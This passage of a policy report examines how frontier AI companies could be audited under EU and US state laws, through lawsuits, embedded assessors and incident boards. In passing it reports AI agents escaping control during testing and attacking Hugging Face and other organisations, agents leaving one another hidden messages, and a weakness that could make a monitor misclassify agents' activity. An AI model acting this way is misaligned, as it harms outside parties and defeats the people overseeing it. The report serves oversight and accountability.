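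It is uncertain whether auditors will go that far. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT. Auditors have no agreed way to judge the risks of long private conversations about someone's marriage or health, which have little in common with web searches. If they check only that OpenAI has written a risk assessment, the first audit could be positive yet provide almost no information about ChatGPT's users.

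### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

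In practice, the first test of whether a model is general-purpose is the amount of computation used to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks that developers of these high-impact models must address, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

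Many system-level risks fall outside this definition. The PocketOS deletion was far too small to count. Pricing agents that keep prices high in many markets could cause large-scale harm, but researchers have produced the effect with companies' cheapest models, so it would be hard to argue that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The DSA's definition covers almost any serious effect on society, but only from services with at least 45 million users.

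### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act's duties are general, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most advanced models to examine more than the model itself.

A developer has to consider how people will use the deployed model and what tools and software will surround it, and keep collecting evidence after release. This evidence can come from user feedback, incident reports and outside researchers. The developer reports its assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public may see only a summary of this report, whereas companies have to publish their DSA audits.

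Under the Code, developers are also supposed to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations can do the work. The evaluators test a model for particular risks, whereas the DSA requires a yearly opinion on the whole company.

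For serious incidents, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident well after it happened. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack until about a week after the main attack.

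### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for its own evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

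The power to evaluate a model is the closest the AI Act comes to a compulsory audit of these developers, but the Commission decides when to use it and may not have enough staff to do so often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

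Enforcement is also split between authorities. If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office enforces both the rules for the model and the requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI. If a toymaker builds a talking bear on the same model, a national authority enforces the disclosure requirement for the bear. The AI Office accepts complaints from companies that build on someone else's model, so the toymaker could report OpenAI if it suspected a breach.

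The first big test of these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's reply was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

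The companies may be able to avoid penalties altogether, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers raised this objection in October because both companies' agents broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Both sides can cite the text of the Act. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did attack real organisations. But that phrase seems to refer to planned tests, and neither company had planned one. The Commission may have a stronger case over the models that the companies also sold. About 5% of the agents in OpenAI's incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7. If those models were already on sale in the EU, an exemption for work done before release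 probably shouldn't cover them.

Most of OpenAI's agents ran on a research model that it never meant to release. For these agents, the Commission would probably have to rely on the Act's preamble, under which developers should manage systemic risk over a model's entire life. If that argument fails, EU auditors could have a right to see how a model behaves with customers but not what it does in the laboratory, where some of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened.

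### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers what companies do with their own models. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the idea is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to check. The paper also presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since nobody yet knows which rules would work.

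The main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. They must also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of internal use. No independent auditor has to check any of this, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

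SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

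Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that takes effect on the same day, but unlike the other two, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The DSA's record suggests that the requirement alone won't achieve much. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a framework will learn far less than one who picks past incidents and checks whether staff followed the framework. Illinois will also have to decide how to treat a company that replaces an auditor that criticized it, as X did.

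A company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion under the DSA and $600 million under the AI Act, but at most $1 million for a first violation in California or New York. The state laws therefore depend much more on publicity and on prosecutors willing to use other laws as well.

### California's suit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, California turned to laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled people about how carefully it tested them.

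Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation. The total will depend much more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is $200,000, but if each of a million misled users does, it is $2.5 billion.

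In the complaint, Bonta states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other targets included the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. The number casts some doubt on OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as an outlier, but the cases may differ greatly in seriousness, and the count doesn't show how many were nearly as serious as that attack.

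OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

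If that is accurate, a state with subpoena power had received much less than the three outsiders OpenAI invited in. A prosecutor doesn't have to accept the limits on scope and publication that the outsiders accepted, but may need years in court to get the same records. The lawsuit could eventually cover the topics the outsiders agreed to leave out, such as why staff didn't stop the tests after the earlier warnings.

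In the suit, Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own assurances that it kept its tests under strict control. An auditor in any of these places can likewise use a company's public safety promises as a standard and check each one against the company's logs and settings, even without an agreed definition of acceptable risk.

### How far each law reaches

All these laws place duties on one company at a time. The DSA covers effects on society, but each service assesses only its own effects. The AI Act covers harm that spreads from a model into other companies' products, but the model's developer may never see those products' records. Misuse spread across several companies' chatbots could therefore go undetected by all of their auditors.

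| Law | The model | The product | The company's practices | Effects across companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Only as part of a service | Yes, if the service is very large | Yes, with a yearly independent audit | Partly, through each service's effects on society |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with the strictest duties on the most advanced | Partly, through disclosure rules and incident reports | Yes, but perhaps not research before release | Partly, when a model's risks spread to products built on it |
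| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Very little | Yes, through published frameworks and incident reports | Very little |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much as in California | Very little | Yes, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Very little |
| California's nuisance and unfair-competition laws | Only as a cause of harm | Yes, if the company misleads people about it | Yes, if they endanger or mislead the public | Yes, for harm to outsiders, but usually after it has happened |

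## Who should conduct the audits

The choice of auditor can matter as much as the duty to have one. When X replaced FTI with BDO as its auditor, its legal duties stayed the same, but the public lost an independent opinion on how X handled systemic risk. An auditor needs access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it and independence from the company. Some audits also require the power to compel a company to hand over records, or the ability to examine several companies at once, and no current auditor has all five of these.

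| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to compel | View across companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially everything | Weak, since the company employs them | Good on procedures, variable on models | Only the board's backing | None |
| Firms the company hires | What the contract or the law provides | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Good on procedures, variable on models | Some, where a law requires the audit | Many clients, but a duty to keep their secrets |
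| Embedded assessors | Deep, within an agreed scope | Better, but they depend on an invitation | High, but few people have it | None | Some, if they work at several companies |
| Government institutes | Mostly by agreement | No commercial ties, but exposed to politics | Variable | Strong for the EU's AI Office, usually weak elsewhere | Yes |
| Researchers and journalists | Public products, users and sources inside companies | Usually strong | Variable | None | Yes, for whatever they can see |
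| An accident-investigation board (a proposal) | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong, if it is separate from the regulator | It would have to recruit | Yes | Yes |

### Auditors on the staff

Large companies in other industries employ internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to its board, not to the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could use internal auditors at three levels. Model-level audits cover dangerous abilities and the filters that restrain them. Governance-level audits cover who can approve or stop a release. System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as access to unreleased models, logging, usage monitoring, detection of API abuse, and incident response.

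Insiders are most useful at the system level, because they can check controls on the live product. An internal auditor could pick 20 past alerts at random, trace each one from the monitor to the person who read it, and compare that person's decision with the written procedure. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and advised that the run could continue. A routine check like this might have shown that such warnings weren't reaching the people in charge of the tests.

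This work also needs fewer scarce specialists, because ordinary skills in security and IT auditing transfer well to it. Gomez and colleagues expect its findings to stay valid longer than those of model tests, since companies change their logging and access controls less often than their models. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen about once every three releases. That may be often enough to check the rules on who can stop a release, but not to check a filter tuned to one model.

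A company can use its own staff, hire an outside firm, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the last arrangement, because the executive can see everything and show the specialists only what they need. Insiders reduce the risk of leaks but raise more doubts about independence. Reporting to the board protects an internal auditor from an angry manager, but not from a board that wants the product released. People outside the company also rarely see the results of internal audits. Internal audits are therefore a good way for a company to find its own faults, but they give the public little reason to believe it has found them.

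### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act have to hire an outside auditor, but they choose the auditor and pay its fees. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to commission regular pollution audits and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, picked at random. The other factories kept the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups over two years.

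The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not pick a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory could not withhold payment over a bad report.
3. Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of the factories and compared their readings with the auditor's.
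4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old one, a modest average effect that came mostly from the worst polluters. The factories received nearly all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the payment, the random assignment or the fear of a second measurement.

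A firm that audits a social network and hopes to keep the contract has much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, but other conditions there were more favourable. Auditors in Gujarat measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, and another engineer could cheaply measure it again. An auditor who judges whether a chatbot company has "properly assessed" a risk has no such limit. Gujarat's regulator could also order a factory to close, which gave the factory a reason to care about an honest report.

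Some of the design would still work for AI. A second team could read a random sample of the transcripts the first team judged harmless, or rerun some of the first team's tests on a stored copy of the model. A regulator could collect fees from all the companies and pay the auditors itself. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because it requires many auditors who can do the same job. Three accounting firms dominate the DSA audits, and few organisations can test whether an AI agent deceives its overseers.

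Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Such a rule might have required X to explain publicly why it replaced FTI.

### Assessors with a desk at the company

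In an *embedded assessment*, an outside evaluator works inside a company with access like an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study led by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could cause the system to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this weakness would have been hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

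Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for a living, so it has an interest in getting more access. But OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of that attack, so there would have been no pre-release test.

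Anthropic and OpenAI have since given assessors access on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

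A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it could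 not examine.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. The terms may still satisfy a weaker commitment OpenAI made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The restrictions matter most when an assessor finds something unexpected. For example, if Transluce found signs that OpenAI's monitors were failing, its agreement might not let it investigate.

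### What GovAI recommends

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as the employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. If the company refuses a request, it should explain why. The assessments should run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. At a minimum, assessors would examine three things:

- **Monitoring of internal agents**, including whether the monitors cover the important activity, catch harmful behaviour and pass their alerts to someone who acts on them.
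- **Security controls and permissions**, including whether agents can get past them.
- **Alignment**, including whether a model behaves deceptively or cheats at any stage of its development, and whether today's training methods will work on stronger models.

At least every three months, the assessors would publish a detailed report with their evidence, doubts and any recommendations the company hadn't yet acted on. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would say whether the removed material mattered to their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government agency.

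The two OpenAI pilots with published lengths ran for fixed periods of six weeks and four months, so neither meets this standard. A short assessment can find a fault, but it can't show whether the company's repair still works six months later. Charnock and colleagues would accept shorter periodic reviews only as an interim measure.

One of their suggestions, exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication, works against the others. The clauses are meant to ease companies' worries about their reputations, but if companies with bad results withdrew, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. Publicly announcing each assessment when it begins would reduce this problem, since readers could then ask what happened to the missing reports.

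The recommendations also focus on AI that companies use internally. An assessor could follow them exactly without examining how a company's chatbot affects lonely users or what customers' agents do. Charnock and colleagues chose internal use because it is urgent and hard to study from outside, and they want assessments to cover more areas later. The same access could be just as valuable for studying the harms this would leave out. For example, only someone inside OpenAI could run an experiment that withholds an update from some users and measures their loneliness.

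Deep access creates risks for the company too. An assessor may overhear trade secrets, and the assessor's organisation may be easier to break into than the company. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and had probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treats both events as near misses. Working on site helps because the assessor can use the company's machines and leave the most sensitive material there.

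### Capture and redaction

Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks working in a company's office can compromise an auditor. He told Krywko that auditors get a badge, join the staff for Friday drinks, and soon find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

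Auditors would form these friendships in the conversations with staff that Chiodo thinks they need most, so keeping them away from staff would make them worse at their job. A company could instead rotate the auditors, or an outside team that had never met the staff could check a sample of their conclusions, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Cooling-off periods address a related problem, which is that an auditor may hope for a job at the company.

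METR's published work, including its November finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, is some evidence against complete capture. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the original and an update reflecting expected changes to the report, and listed the differences between them. An assessor that only wanted to please its host would have had little reason to publish the original. But these examples can't show what METR softened or left out.

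METR's need for companies' goodwill affects its work. In the report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that the risk of discouraging future invitations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI that went beyond redactions.

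Few auditors are this candid, and the statement makes the report more credible in one way, since readers know what kind of bias to look for. It also shows that removing payment does not remove all pressure on an auditor. METR took no money from OpenAI, so it did not face the pressure that corrupted Gujarat's audits, but it still needed access that OpenAI controlled. Paying assessors from a central fund would not solve that problem, but a legal right of access would, because the company could no longer respond to criticism by withdrawing the invitation.

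Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the company to keep the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo told Krywko that a proposal that starts with such a right has already failed on safety. Amodei replies that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards remains wary because she expects companies to redact for political and business reasons.

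A company can withhold much of an audit's evidence without hiding its conclusion, as an assessment from November 2026 shows. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the assessors could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

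That is a legitimate reason, and publishing such details could make AI development less safe. But withholding them weakens one of the best safeguards against capture. Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge their work. Companies would then find it much harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other scientists' opinions would have been especially useful in this case.

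Most of that assessment took place before the October terms, under which Anthropic's right to redact is supposed to be narrow. But a rule that lets a company remove proprietary information might have permitted many of the same redactions. A better compromise would be to let a second, independent team read the unredacted version and publish whether it agrees. Brundage and colleagues would also send full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

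### Government institutes, researchers and journalists

Government institutes avoid the commercial conflict of interest, and they can test models from many developers in the same way, as the UK AI Security Institute did with RealityTest. But an institute that tests unreleased models by agreement has much the same reason as METR to keep companies willing to cooperate. The EU's AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, but it may be short of staff. Governments also have interests of their own, since they may want their country's AI companies to succeed or may be customers of the companies they test.

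Outside researchers and journalists depend least on the companies' goodwill. CCDH and The New York Times measured Grok's sexualised images without X's permission, and reporters persuaded OpenAI employees to talk about users in crisis. Their weakness is that they can't take a random sample of private conversations or check an agent's settings. They have to rely on sampling what a product does in public and on what insiders are willing to tell them. They also face legal risk, and Musk has sued CCDH.

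Few organisations employ people with all the skills an audit needs. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. For a product like ChatGPT, the team would need people who know about training, security and user interfaces, as well as psychologists and statisticians to assess harms to users. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. A consortium could also combine strengths that no single auditor has. For example, an internal team could extract the records while an outside statistician chose the sample and a university group interviewed users.

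### Checking the auditors

Customers and regulators who read an audit have little way to tell whether the auditor was careful. Brundage and colleagues make three proposals relevant to this problem.

One option is an accreditation programme with several grades, plus endorsements for specialties. A group that is excellent at testing for biological risks might not know how to study emotional dependence, and endorsements would make that clear to buyers. Accreditation could exclude capable newcomers if established firms wrote the requirements, so the programme would need to test what auditors can do, perhaps by giving each applicant a system with known faults and counting how many they find.

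Another is legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to those who follow established good practice and design it so that victims of real harm can still hold someone responsible. This protection would help small nonprofits like CCDH most, because a lawsuit can be very expensive for them even if a court dismisses it.

The most ambitious proposal is an "auditor of auditors", which Brundage and colleagues model on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also address the weaknesses of the DSA audits in ways that an individual client cannot. For example, if several firms withheld their opinions whenever the Commission opened an investigation,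 it could write a rule on when auditors may do that.

Even better auditors would examine only the risks their mandate covers. Brundage and colleagues name four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Their design leaves out *structural risks*, which arise when AI reshapes institutions and incentives. In the simulated job market, where some applicants got no interviews, every firm could pass an audit of its own hiring tool because no firm had made a false claim or broken a rule.

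### Harm that crosses companies

The same problem is more urgent for misuse spread across several companies' chatbots, because no auditor has both a mandate to look for it and the data to find it. The closest thing to a cross-company audit is METR's pilot of February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR was assessing the risk from agents that the companies use themselves, not tracing misusers from one company's chatbot to another's.

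To see what a shared view could add, suppose a million people use the same two chatbots and 100 of them misuse both. Each company's monitor flags half of the misusers and 1% of everyone else.

| | Misusers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| Both companies flag the same person | 25 | 100 | 20% |

One company would have to investigate about 10,000 people to find 50 misusers. An auditor with two companies' lists of flagged users could investigate only the 125 people on both and find 25. The real gain would be smaller, because the two monitors would tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a security researcher or a crime novelist who might look suspicious to both. The auditor would also have to know that two accounts belong to the same person, which a careful criminal will try to hide.

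Companies already exchange some intelligence about attackers, and they could share such signals too. But Cotra writes that sharing detailed information with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and that attempts at a private programme for evidence about risk have proved very difficult. Customers may also object if one company shares a flag on them with all the others, especially if they can't find out about it or appeal.

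A public body could collect reports of suspected misuse from AI companies. US banks must already report suspicious transactions to a unit of the Treasury, where investigators can connect reports from different banks. A similar unit for AI could receive only account details and a category of suspected misuse, and request a conversation only with a court's approval. The state would still have a list of people whose private questions an automated system had flagged, most of them innocent. That might be acceptable for attacks on hospitals or power grids, but it would be much harder to justify for minor fraud.

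Shared incident reporting requires companies to disclose less, because it covers system failures instead of customers' behaviour. In US aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes warnings. The regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. If AI companies had a similar channel, OpenAI's staff could have reported in May 2026 that agents in training were leaving one another messages. Other developers could then have searched their own records before the attack in July. Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, and a company can still hide one.

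For the few incidents that do serious damage, an investigator needs the right to demand records. The US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas after a plane crash. It can't fine anyone, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so manufacturers have less to fear from helping it. A similar board for AI could have collected records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face, chosen the dates of its investigation, and asked why staff let the tests continue. It also wouldn't have depended on OpenAI's permission for future investigations.

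The board would need independence as well as power. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacking incidents, but gave it no power to issue subpoenas. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into telephone networks. Fixed terms and a budget set in law would make a similar dismissal harder.

Existing regulators can already do parts of this job. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission used its study powers to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to report how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Competition authorities can demand records from several firms whose pricing agents keep prices high. Lawmakers could extend such powers to incidents and misuse involving several AI companies sooner than they could create a new board.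 But companies will answer less candidly if the agency questioning them can also sue, which is the main reason to keep accident investigations separate from punishment.

A board that investigates after the damage will not catch a fraud in progress, and investigators cannot learn why hundreds of agents attacked another company from a file of suspicious accounts. The two jobs also call for different limits, since finding misuse involves private conversations between customers and chatbots, while investigating emergent harm mostly involves a company's own tests. Confidential incident reports are the easiest place to start, because companies could send them without sacrificing customers' privacy.
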